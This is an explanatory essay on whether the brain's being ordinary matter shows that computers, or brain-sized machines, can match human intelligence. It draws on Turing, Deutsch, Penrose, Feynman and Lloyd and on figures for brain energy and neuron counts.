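# Does Substrate Matter for Intelligence? The Argument from Ordinary Matter

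## The argument and its three versions

The argument from ordinary matter is a common case for the possibility of machine intelligence. The human brain produces human intelligence and is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else, so the argument's defenders conclude that a machine can be as intelligent as a person. AI researchers, philosophers and writers on AI risk all use some form of the argument, but their conclusions differ. Some conclude only that some kind of artificial system could match the brain, others that a digital computer could. People also stretch the argument to a machine no bigger than a brain, which is a much stronger claim.

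Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, gave a very short version of the argument in a speech to University of Toronto graduates on 6 June 2025. He said that AI will one day do everything people can do. His reason, in the extract that Shimabukuro (2025) published, was that the brain "is a biological computer", and he asked why a digital computer could not then do the same things. He called this the "one sentence summary" of his case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he thought AI might reach that point in three, five or perhaps ten years. That timetable needs evidence about engineering, which his claim about the brain does not provide.

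Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the argument at more length in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Brains, they write, "are made of parts", and people can in principle understand those parts and build computers that do the same things. They compare doubts about this to vitalism, the belief that living things ran on something other than ordinary chemistry. Lord Kelvin, a pioneer of thermodynamics, thought the influence of life on matter was infinitely beyond the science of his day. Yet Friedrich Wöhler had already made urea, a component of urine, by purely chemical means in 1828, and living things turned out to run on ordinary chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect intelligence to go the same way. They argue that it seems mysterious because people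 don't yet understand it in detail, not because it is mysterious in itself.

This record is good evidence against a special ingredient in living matter. It bears less directly on computers, because a chemist who makes urea makes the same molecule a body does, whereas a computer that matched a brain would get the same results from a different material. The examples of chess and picture-making are closer to that case, since computers came to do in silicon what people had done with neurons.

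A substrate is the physical material that carries out a process, such as neurons or silicon circuits. A waiter can add up a bill on an abacus or a pocket calculator and get the same total, although the substrate differs. Here, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, and it is judged by what a system can do. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world, whatever was or was not going on inside them.

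### The premises

With those meanings fixed, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The human brain produces human intelligence.
2. The brain consists of ordinary matter and works by physical law alone.
3. Whatever one arrangement of ordinary matter does by physical law, some artificial arrangement can also do.

Therefore some artificial system can match the brain's intelligence.

Chalmers sets out a related argument that he calls the emulation argument. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, and that if they do emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level. By a machine he means a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way, so his first premise is premise 2 in other words. His conclusion is a cautious forecast that such AI will exist before long, by which he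 means within centuries, unless disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stop it.

Someone who thinks that a nonphysical mind steers the brain will deny premise 2 and doubt that engineers can build or imitate such a mind. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger form of dualism. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

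One argument for premise 3 appeals to evolution. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should in principle be able to do it much faster. He grants that an opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. That reply suggests human-level intelligence is harder to produce, but it gives no reason to think only brains could ever have it.

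### From some machine to a computer, and from a computer to a small one

The conclusion above, the possibility claim, is that some artificial system, of whatever kind or size, can match the brain's intelligence. The system might be a digital computer, a vat of laboratory-grown neurons, or a device that nobody has thought of yet. Chalmers relies on this breadth when he answers the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Even if Penrose is right, his argument does not rule out an artificial system that exploits the same processes, and Chalmers's case does not require an AI to be computational.

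Sutskever argues for more than the possibility claim, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares when they write about computers. They make the digital claim, that a digital computer with enough time, memory and energy can match the brain's intelligence. Penrose's objection doesn't affect the possibility claim, but it is a serious threat to the digital claim. To answer it, the argument needs something like the following.

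4. A digital computer with enough time, memory and energy can calculate what any arrangement of matter such as the brain will do, as closely as anyone needs.

Sutskever reaches the same conclusion more directly by calling the brain a computer, which already assumes that what the brain does is computation. Others, such as David Deutsch in his work on universal computers, argue for premise 4 from physics.

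Premise 4 concerns simulating a brain, which means reproducing its internal workings step by step. Matching a brain means doing what it can do, by whatever method. A dishwasher matches a person at cleaning plates, but it does not simulate the person scrubbing them. Simulation is therefore only one route to the digital claim. Even if no computer could simulate a brain, one that worked differently might still do everything a brain can do.

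The phrase "given enough time, memory and energy" raises a second distinction, between what is computable and what is feasible. A task is computable if some program can finish it, and feasible if the program can finish with resources that people could have. A thief who tries every combination of a three-dial bicycle lock, one a second, needs at most 17 minutes. With twelve dials the same method still works, but it can take about 32,000 years. The digital claim is about what is computable, so someone can accept it and expect nothing practical to come of it. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) comes close to this position for machines far more intelligent than people. It holds that such machines are possible in principle, but that with present semiconductor technology their computations would need far more energy than civilisation has. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in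 *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treats the two questions separately. He grants that sufficiently powerful computers can perform any cognitive task the brain can, and uses the report to examine how powerful they would need to be.

The size claim is that a machine of about the brain's size, mass or power use can match the brain's intelligence. This doesn't follow from premises 1 to 4, because none of them includes these quantities. The argument needs a further premise about size, mass or power use.

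5. Some machine can do the brain's work in about the same space, with about the same mass, or on about the same power.

The scaling fallacy is to infer the size claim from the fact that the brain is ordinary matter, without premise 5. (The name is unrelated to the scaling laws of machine learning, which describe how AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power.) For example, lead-acid and lithium batteries are both ordinary matter and both store charge, but a lead-acid battery small enough to fit in a phone would run it for a few hours at most. Neither Sutskever's sentence nor the essay by Yudkowsky and Soares mentions size. A listener commits the fallacy by adding that the brain does everything on the power of a dim light bulb and concluding that a computer can do the same.

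Physics certainly permits a brain-sized intelligent system, because brains exist. An engineer who could assemble neurons one by one into a working copy would have an artificial system of the right size, and in that sense premise 5 needs almost no further assumption. But the copy would use the brain's own substrate. For a machine made of silicon, or of anything else that differs from living tissue, premise 5 assumes that the other material can do as much per kilogram or per watt as neurons do. That may be true, but finding out takes measurements and engineering, and the digital claim does not depend on the answer. Frontier, which *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* lists as the fastest supercomputer of its time, draws 21 million watts. If a program on Frontier matched a human brain, the digital claim would be true, even though the machine would be using about a million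 times the brain's power.

### The brain's own figures

Testing the size claim requires figures for the brain, and some of the familiar ones are less reliable than they seem. An adult brain weighs roughly 1.3 to 1.5 kilograms. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Alain Goriely (2024) reviews two studies that counted neurons. The four male brains in one averaged 1,509 grams, and the five female brains in the other averaged 1,291 grams.

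The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from those four male brains. Goriely used them to estimate the population average and got a range of 73 to 99 billion. The same calculation gave 61 to 73 billion for the five female brains. Both teams reported using the same technique, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap between their results. So 86 billion is a reasonable round number with an uncertainty of tens of billions.

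Synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another, are even harder to count, and the best counts cover only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, estimated 164 trillion from the brains of five young men. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, give about 150 trillion. Calculations for the whole brain often use a rounder figure, such as the thousand trillion assumed in one that Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) quotes. Another common shortcut is to assume 7,000 synapses per neuron, an average that AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, traces to the neocortex. Multiplying it by the neocortex's roughly 20 billion neurons gives 140 trillion synapses, close to the counts. Extrapolating it to all 86 billion neurons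 in the brain gives about 600 trillion.

The brain uses about 17 to 20 watts. Yongjun Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives 20 watts, and *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 400 kilocalories a day, or a little over 19 watts. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report that the brain makes up 2 percent of body weight and accounts for 20 percent of the body's resting metabolism. For an adult whose body uses 85 to 100 watts at rest, that is 17 to 20 watts.

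Lower figures of 10 or 12 watts for the brain also circulate, and at least part of the difference comes from how the energy is counted. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) arrives at 9.6 watts by counting only the energy that cells can use. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,801 kilojoules, of which 1,235 are available for the work of neurons. Counting all the energy released raises the 9.6 watts to about 22. The higher figure is the fair one to compare with a computer, since a computer's power rating also includes the energy it loses as heat.

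Very little of this power goes to any particular thought. Jamadar and colleagues report that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5 percent more energy than the brain uses at rest. The 20 watts keep a whole organ alive and ready, and a machine might not need power for all of that.

### Three questions that people run together

There are three separate questions about a machine: whether it can do what people do, which is a question about capability; whether it would have the same mental states, such as beliefs or pains; and whether it would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that machine. A satellite navigator finds the way to the station as well as a local does. It is debatable whether it believes that the station is on the left, and hardly anyone thinks it feels relief when it arrives.

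Even people who work on AI often encounter the question of whether it has subjective experience together with the question of whether it could outsmart humans. Geoffrey Hinton, once Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, discussed both in a lecture, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Answering one does not settle the other. Chalmers describes the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block as arguing that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Even if they are right, their argument does not refute the possibility claim or the digital claim, because both concern what the system can do.

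The distinction between matching and simulating matters more for mental states and consciousness than for capability. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, not just its outputs, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mind. This does not imply that a machine that gets the same results by other means would duplicate them too. Philosophers have mostly debated the material of minds in terms of mental states. They call the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems multiple realisability. This report is mainly about capability and covers consciousness only where a philosopher's argument connects the two.

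## The case that a computer can do whatever a brain does

The case for the digital claim starts in 1936, before electronic computers existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define exactly what a person can work out just by following rules. At the time, thousands of people did calculations by rote for a living, with the job title "computer". Turing described an imaginary machine that works as they did. It reads a symbol on a paper tape, finds the matching rule in a fixed list, writes a symbol and moves one square along the tape.

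An ordinary Turing machine does a single job, such as multiplying two numbers. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other Turing machine. It stores the other machine's instructions on its own tape and carries them out one by one. A modern computer does much the same when it runs a program, which is why one laptop can both play chess and keep accounts.

A universal machine can be made of almost anything that stores symbols and changes them by rule. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes one made of beer cans in *Flesh and Machines* (2002), with each can representing a bit by standing upright or upside down. He points out that the cans could do the same computations as a silicon chip, but billions of times more slowly.

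### From rote calculation to physics

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. Some problems, such as the halting problem, have no effective method. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

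The Church-Turing thesis doesn't prove that a computer can do whatever a brain does, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It covers only work that can be done by an effective method, which requires no insight, such as adding up a column of figures. If a clerk doing the sums thinks of a better way to lay out the ledger, the thesis doesn't settle whether a Turing machine could have had the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that some of the claims that now go by the thesis's name are at best "very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed.

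The argument about brains depends on a claim about physics. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write down in full. A program perfectly simulates a system if it makes the computer behave, seen from outside, exactly as the system does. Experimenters who prepared both in the same way and measured them would find the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

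This principle could turn out to be false. Deutsch argues that calculators can add only because the laws of physics happen to permit machines that add, and that mathematics alone does not guarantee this. He gives his principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either directly, but physicists would have to give up either one if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

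He also found that the principle fails for a Turing machine in classical physics. A classical object can be in a continuous range of states, as a ball can be at any point along a shelf, whereas a Turing machine has only a countable list of possible inputs. It can therefore approximate the object but not simulate it perfectly. In quantum theory the principle does hold for any system with a finite-dimensional state space, provided that the computer is a quantum one. Work on black holes suggests that every system inside a limited surface is of this kind. The formula that Deutsch quotes for the greatest number of distinguishable states is

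N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG),

where A is the area of the surface, c the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. For a sphere 14 centimetres across, about the size of a brain, N has more than 10⁶⁷ digits. It is finite all the same, which is what the argument requires. Deutsch left open whether everything in nature obeys the principle, though he thought the little that physicists knew supported it.

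The digital claim is about ordinary computers, not quantum ones. Deutsch showed that his quantum computer can do some tasks faster than a Turing machine but computes exactly the same mathematical functions. When Brooks suggested in his talk *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor* (2019) that classical computation could not handle quantum information processing, the physicist Frank Wilczek interrupted from the audience to say that it could and was "just slower". An ordinary computer would still only approximate a brain, but premise 4 requires only an approximation.

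In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can reproduce, in as much detail as anyone likes, whatever the laws of physics make objects do. Because brains are physical objects, he concludes that artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program with all the cognitive abilities of a person, "must be possible". He also complains that the field had made no progress in six decades. The two views are compatible because his argument shows that a suitable program exists but not how to find it.

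### Why a finite brain has computable behaviour

The same conclusion follows from a brain's inputs and outputs, without quantum theory. Signals arrive along a finite number of nerve fibres and leave along others. Every signal contains some noise, so the brain cannot distinguish two inputs that differ by less than a certain amount. Over a lifetime, a brain can therefore receive only a finite number of distinguishable input sequences. Each sequence has an output, or a set of possible outputs with their probabilities.

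In principle, someone could list the brain's response to every possible sequence of inputs in a finite table. Any such table is computable, since a program can contain it. If the brain's responses are partly random, the program can draw random numbers with the right probabilities. But the table would be far too large to build. One minute of input at only 1,000 bits a second has 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. That number has about 18,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

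If the laws that govern the brain are computable, the program can be far shorter. It stores a description of the brain at one moment, uses the laws to calculate the state a tiny fraction of a second later, and repeats. The description has to round off quantities such as voltages and concentrations, but no brain could rely on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage, because heat constantly jostles its molecules. If the rounding errors are much smaller than this noise, and the program adds random noise of its own, it keeps everything the brain can reliably use.

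None of these steps limits how long the program takes, how much memory it fills or how much energy it uses. The beer cans could run it too, but they might need centuries to produce a two-word greeting. The digital claim allows for a program this slow, and the next section discusses what it leaves out by doing so.

### Physics that no computer can calculate

Penrose rejects the assumption that the brain's laws are computable. His argument, as Brooks summarises it, begins with the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A computer that proves theorems works from a fixed set of axioms, so there are truths it cannot prove. Penrose believes that human mathematicians do not have this limit and therefore cannot be computers. Since he also believes that the mind is physical, he looks for a process in the brain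 that cannot be computed. He suggests quantum effects in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells.

Brooks replies that Penrose refuses to accept that mathematicians have limits. The details of Gödel's theorem support this reply. Gödel's unprovable statement for a set of axioms is true only if the axioms are consistent, so a mathematician must know that they are consistent to know that the statement is true. She may well know this for simple axioms, but a computer with stronger axioms can prove it too. To show that she is not a computer, she would have to know that all her own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Nobody has shown that people can know this about themselves, and mathematicians do make mistakes.

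Familiar quantum effects in microtubules would not take the brain beyond computation, because a quantum computer computes no function that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose therefore needs physics that nobody has yet discovered. The idea is coherent, and Deutsch describes how physicists might test a theory that predicted a device able to solve a problem like the halting problem. But there is no sign of such a device in the brain. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch writes that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation find exotic physics an implausible source of the brain's abilities, though he doesn't argue the point there.

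If Penrose were nevertheless right, premise 4 would be false, because no computer could calculate a brain's next state from the laws of physics. The giant table would still exist, so the digital claim, read literally, would still be true. But that would not help its defenders much, since nobody could fill in the table without already knowing what the brain would do. A better defense is that a computer might match people by other methods. To rule that out, Penrose would need to name a task that people reliably do and no program can, and the argument from Gödel does not provide one.

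### Complex systems and chaos

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith put artificial general intelligence in the same class as a perpetual motion machine. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to reproduce the human neurocognitive system in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They hold that no such model is possible because the brain is a complex system. Among their reasons are that a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and that averages over space and time lose information about it.

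William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they have shown only that nobody knows how to build such a model. He notes that they often write that "existing" or "known" mathematics cannot do the job, which leaves room for mathematics not yet invented. They claim the kind of impossibility that Turing proved for the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. They appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics. The specialists they cite on complex systems, Thurner and colleagues, describe such systems as "algorithmic".

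Rapaport also denies that a machine would need to reproduce the brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the moon is unreachable because only a ladder could reach it and no ladder is long enough. They also want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard that human drivers don't meet.

Chess shows that a machine can match one of the brain's abilities without copying the brain, though success at one game proves little about intelligence in general. Brooks tells how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who saw that chess programs did not play as people do, claimed that no machine would ever beat him, and then lost to one in 1967. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Its programmers had no model of Kasparov's brain, and it won by looking at 200 million positions a second, which no human player can do.

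Landgrebe and Smith have a better point about approximation. They write that the results of an approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". The worry is that small errors grow very fast in a chaotic system. Rapaport seems to miss this, because he takes the claim to be about how hard the computation would be. If a simulation of a woman's brain starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every tenth of a second, it will be as large as the quantity itself after two seconds. The simulation can then no longer predict what she will think next.

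This drift would defeat any attempt to predict her, but small disturbances affect her real brain in the same way. If a few molecules had moved differently at breakfast, she might have spent the morning on another train of thought, and she would have been just as intelligent. A simulation that drifts away from her may drift into thoughts she could have had. Weather models can similarly produce a believable year of Paris weather, with storms and dry spells in about the right proportions, even though they cannot predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

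Rapaport remarks that human intelligence covers a range and that a machine only has to get within it. This is therefore a better answer to the problem of chaos than the one he gives. It assumes that errors leave the simulation working like a healthy brain, but a bad model might drift into something like a seizure. Modellers would have to get the brain's general dynamics right, which is hard but much easier than predicting every thought of one person.

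### People as machines but perhaps not computers

Brooks is a harder critic to answer because he accepts the argument from ordinary matter. In *Flesh and Machines* he calls people machines, including himself and his children, and describes a person as a big bag of skin full of biomolecules that interact by rules. But he takes no position there on whether people are more than conventional computers. In the 2019 talk he returns to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. He agrees with its conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but questions the claim in the next paragraph that if a machine can do a job, "an automatic calculator" can simulate the machine. He therefore accepts the possibility claim and wants to see an argument for the digital claim.

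Brooks's doubts come partly from animals. Polyclad flatworms have about 2,000 neurons. Experimenters cut out one worm's brain and put it into another worm backwards. The worm walked backwards for a while and then got better at walking. Brooks thinks growth and local adaptation explain this better than computation does. In *Beyond Computation*, Brooks (2002) also notes that people have always compared the brain to their best technology, including a hydrodynamic system, a steam engine, a telephone exchange and a digital computer. He expects that some children's book already compares it to the World Wide Web.

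The history of these comparisons is a good reason to be wary of "the brain is a computer", on which Sutskever's version of the argument depends. It is less of a problem for Deutsch. In the Oxford Martin School essay, he answers the same complaint from Searle by saying that the universality of computation is not a metaphor, because it follows from the known laws of physics. Nobody could set up a telephone exchange to work out what a steam engine will do, but a computer can calculate the behaviour of both. It can also model a flatworm's nerves growing back, even if the worm computes nothing.

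This fits with Brooks's guess in *Flesh and Machines* that what is missing is some new mathematics of living systems, which he calls "the juice". He does not think it will need new physics. If he is right, researchers may be unable to write the program until someone finds that mathematics. That would be an obstacle to building the machine, but it would count against the digital claim only if no program could compute the mathematics. Brooks also remarks that matter constantly does things that would take an enormous amount of computation to reproduce, such as folding large molecules into shape, but the digital claim already assumes a computer with whatever resources it needs.

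### Simulated fire

A computer model of a fire does not burn anything. In The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, an engineer and neuroscientist uses this familiar point to argue against trying to build general intelligence on computers. A trainee who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne when he gets out. The writer thinks that researchers who expect a computer model of a brain to be intelligent are making the same mistake as a trainee who expects to step out in London. He would rather build artificial brain tissue from the materials of the chip industry, so that it has the brain's electrical signals and fields and not just a description of them. He too accepts the possibility claim and objects only to using computers.

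Whether a simulation can replace the original depends on what the original is for. A simulated fire gives no heat and a simulated flight takes no one anywhere, but a simulated calculation still gives an answer. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator down to its transistors, and the simulated calculator adds 17 and 25, the screen shows 42, which is the actual sum and which a shopkeeper could use to charge a customer. Rapaport argues more generally that a software copy of a process can be the real thing when the process works on information, and he counts cognition among such processes.

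When engineers test an autopilot in a flight simulator, the aircraft is imaginary, but the autopilot really does work out how far to move the rudder. The same software will steer a real plane if the engineers connect it to one. A brain similarly receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles, which do the lifting and walking. A simulated brain that produced the right signals could control a robot's arm, and it could solve an equation or plan a journey without a body.

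The objection holds for some of what a brain does. A real brain releases hormones into the blood and gives off heat, and a simulated one would need extra equipment to do either. The objection may also hold for consciousness, discussed in a later section, if consciousness depends on the brain's physical processes and not just on its computation. But intelligence here is defined by results, and a correct solution is still correct when a simulation produces it.

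## Why ordinary matter and equal size do not give equal capability

Suppose the digital claim is true, and some computer runs a program that matches a person. Divide the mass of that computer by the mass of a brain and call the result R. The digital claim sets no upper limit on R, so a computer as heavy as the moon would satisfy it. The size claim needs a machine whose R is about 1 or less. (Volume or power use would give a similar ratio.)

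The scaling fallacy rests on the assumption that R can be about 1. The mistake is easy to make because universal computers can all compute the same functions, but they can differ enormously in how much hardware, time and energy they need.

### What a simulator may cost

In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Richard Feynman (1982) proposed that the number of elements in a computer should grow only in proportion to the space and time it simulates. The computer may double in size to simulate twice as much matter, for example. If it would have to grow exponentially, Feynman wrote, "I consider that against the rules", and he acknowledged that he had made the rules up.

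Classical physics seems to pass this test because what happens at a point depends only on conditions nearby a moment earlier. An engineer could divide space into small cells, give each cell its own processor, and let neighbouring processors exchange results. Twice as many cells would need twice as many processors. The main difficulty Feynman saw was that classical space is continuous, while the cells are discrete. This matters for the exact simulation he wanted, but not for a good approximation.

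Quantum physics seems to need too much memory to simulate on an ordinary computer. Take particles that have two states each, such as electrons whose spin points up or down. To describe one particle, a computer stores two numbers called amplitudes, which determine the probabilities of the two states. Two particles have four joint states, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ, and each joint state needs its own amplitude. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 particles take 17 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Fifty particles have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about 1.1 million billion, and take 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Adding one more particle doubles that. A single cell contains far more than 300 particles, but even 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

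This count alone doesn't show that the simulation is impossible, because there may be a way to avoid storing all the numbers. Feynman pointed out that classical particles moving at random raise the same problem. If each of R particles can be at any of N points, there are Nᴿ arrangements, each with its own probability. (Here R is the number of particles, not the mass ratio above.) But a computer doesn't need to store those probabilities. It can run many simulations in which the particles move at random with the right odds. Similarly, a bridge player can estimate how often one hand gets all four aces by dealing a few thousand times, without listing the 5 × 10²⁸ possible deals.

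Feynman tried to do the same for quantum systems. He rewrote the quantum equations to look like rules for random moves, but some of the "probabilities" came out negative, and a computer cannot make a move with negative probability. He showed where the problem arises using an experiment with pairs of photons. Two observers each measure the polarisation of one photon, and whenever they set their instruments to the same angle, they get the same result. If the photons carried instructions that fixed every result in advance, observers whose instruments were 30 degrees apart would agree at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum theory predicts that they agree three-quarters of the time, and experiments confirm this.

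The photon experiment rules out a computer whose parts respond only to what is near them. It doesn't rule out efficient simulation in general, since an ordinary computer that knows both angles can easily produce agreement three-quarters of the time. The difficulty is simulating hundreds of interacting particles efficiently. Most physicists and computer scientists believe that no classical method can do this for every quantum system, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle an old open question in computer science, whether some problems that can be solved with modest memory need an enormous amount of time.

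Feynman suggested building the computer out of quantum parts. He believed that such a machine could imitate any quantum system and still obey his rule. If he and the majority are right, a quantum device with a few hundred parts could do a job for which a classical computer would need more memory than the universe could supply. Both machines would be made of ordinary matter and could compute the same functions, but the classical one would have to be vastly larger. The scaling fallacy therefore fails as a general rule about computers, whatever turns out to be true of brains.

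### The same material in a different arrangement

Objects made of the same material can also differ greatly in size and still have the same capability. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives an example in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). A person who cannot add has to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book could list every possible set of twenty numbers with its total, but it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, too many for the book to exist. Another book could explain in a page or two how to add a column of digits and carry. Both books would be paper and ink, and both would give the right answer every time.

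The contrast is just as sharp in silicon. A one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram, so a brain's weight in cards would hold some 5,600 terabytes. A table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries and need about 500 million terabytes, roughly 100,000 times what the cards could hold. A cheap pocket calculator can add any of these pairs with a few thousand transistors, because its circuits carry out a method instead of storing the answers.

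*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) imagines a machine that converses by using a table. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing, and the machine looks up what the two sides have typed so far to find its next line. Block wanted to show that a machine could converse sensibly and have no more intelligence than a toaster. If intelligence means capability, as it does here, the machine would be an excellent talker for an hour, but its table would be enormous. If the human types 6,000 characters, with an average of only two sensible choices for each, the table needs about 10¹⁸⁰⁰ entries. A table for a two-hour conversation would need the square of that number, whereas a person can talk for two hours with the same brain.

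In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that for a conversation of any fixed length, a large enough lookup table could pass as human. Someone who thinks that no machine could do so for an hour therefore has to argue that every program capable of it is too large or too slow to run. The claim about equal size also depends on which programs fit in a machine of that size, so a proof that some program exists cannot establish it.

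Chess computers show how much arrangement can matter. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, filled two cabinets and weighed more than a tonne. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone and searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better chips made it possible to run a serious chess program on a phone, but the program could manage with a ten-thousandth of the search because it had better methods of choosing and judging positions.

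### Brains of different sizes

Brains allow a similar comparison because they are all made of the same kinds of cell. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that a cow's brain is over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. A honeybee, whose brain weighs about a milligram, navigates mazes and landscapes about as well as some mammals do. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than the bee's, and signals take over 100 times longer to cross it.

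Part of the explanation is that larger animals have more skin to sense and more muscle to control. Another part is how closely their neurons are packed. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, but Jon Kaas, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, and his colleagues found that most primate neurons hardly grow. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles, whereas in rodents it rises by only 60 percent. A rodent with 100 billion neurons, Scientific American's round figure for humans, would need a 45-kilogram brain.

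Later neuron counts have made the contrast clearer. *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) counted the neurons of an African elephant, and *Birds Have Primate-like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) counted those of 28 bird species. The last column below gives the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex for mammals and in the pallium, which has a similar function, for birds.

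| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | about 1.4 kg | about 86 billion | 16 to 20 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

An elephant's brain has about three times the mass of a human's and about three times as many neurons. But about 98 percent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. A macaw's pallium has slightly more neurons than a macaque's cortex, although the macaque's whole brain is four times heavier.

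Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, told Scientific American that the only close match with intelligence across species is the number of cortical neurons combined with how fast they work. That fits the table, where humans have the most cortical neurons. It is still a rough guide, because researchers judge intelligence across species by how complex the animals' behaviour is, and no test ranks ravens and elephants on one scale. But even without a precise scale, if one mammal can have three times the brain mass of another and be less intelligent, mass is a poor basis for predicting what a silicon machine can do.

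### What a kilogram does fix

Mass does set one limit on computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd worked it out for an imaginary one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He starts from a result in quantum mechanics, the Margolus-Levitin theorem. To carry out a logical operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that can be told apart from it, and a system with average energy E needs at least a time

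t = πħ / 2E

to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If the computer could use all of it, the limit would be

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The design of the computer does not change this number. If an engineer spreads the energy over twice as many logic gates, each gate runs at half the speed. Lloyd also derives a limit on memory, about 10³¹ bits for a litre, from the number of states the matter can be in.

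No brain or computer comes near these limits. Frontier performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second and is far heavier than a kilogram. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) estimates that a whole human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second, using a very generous count in which every chemical bond that forms or breaks is an operation. The limit for 1.4 kilograms is still more than 10²⁸ times higher. Lloyd says real computers fall so far short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to register a single bit.

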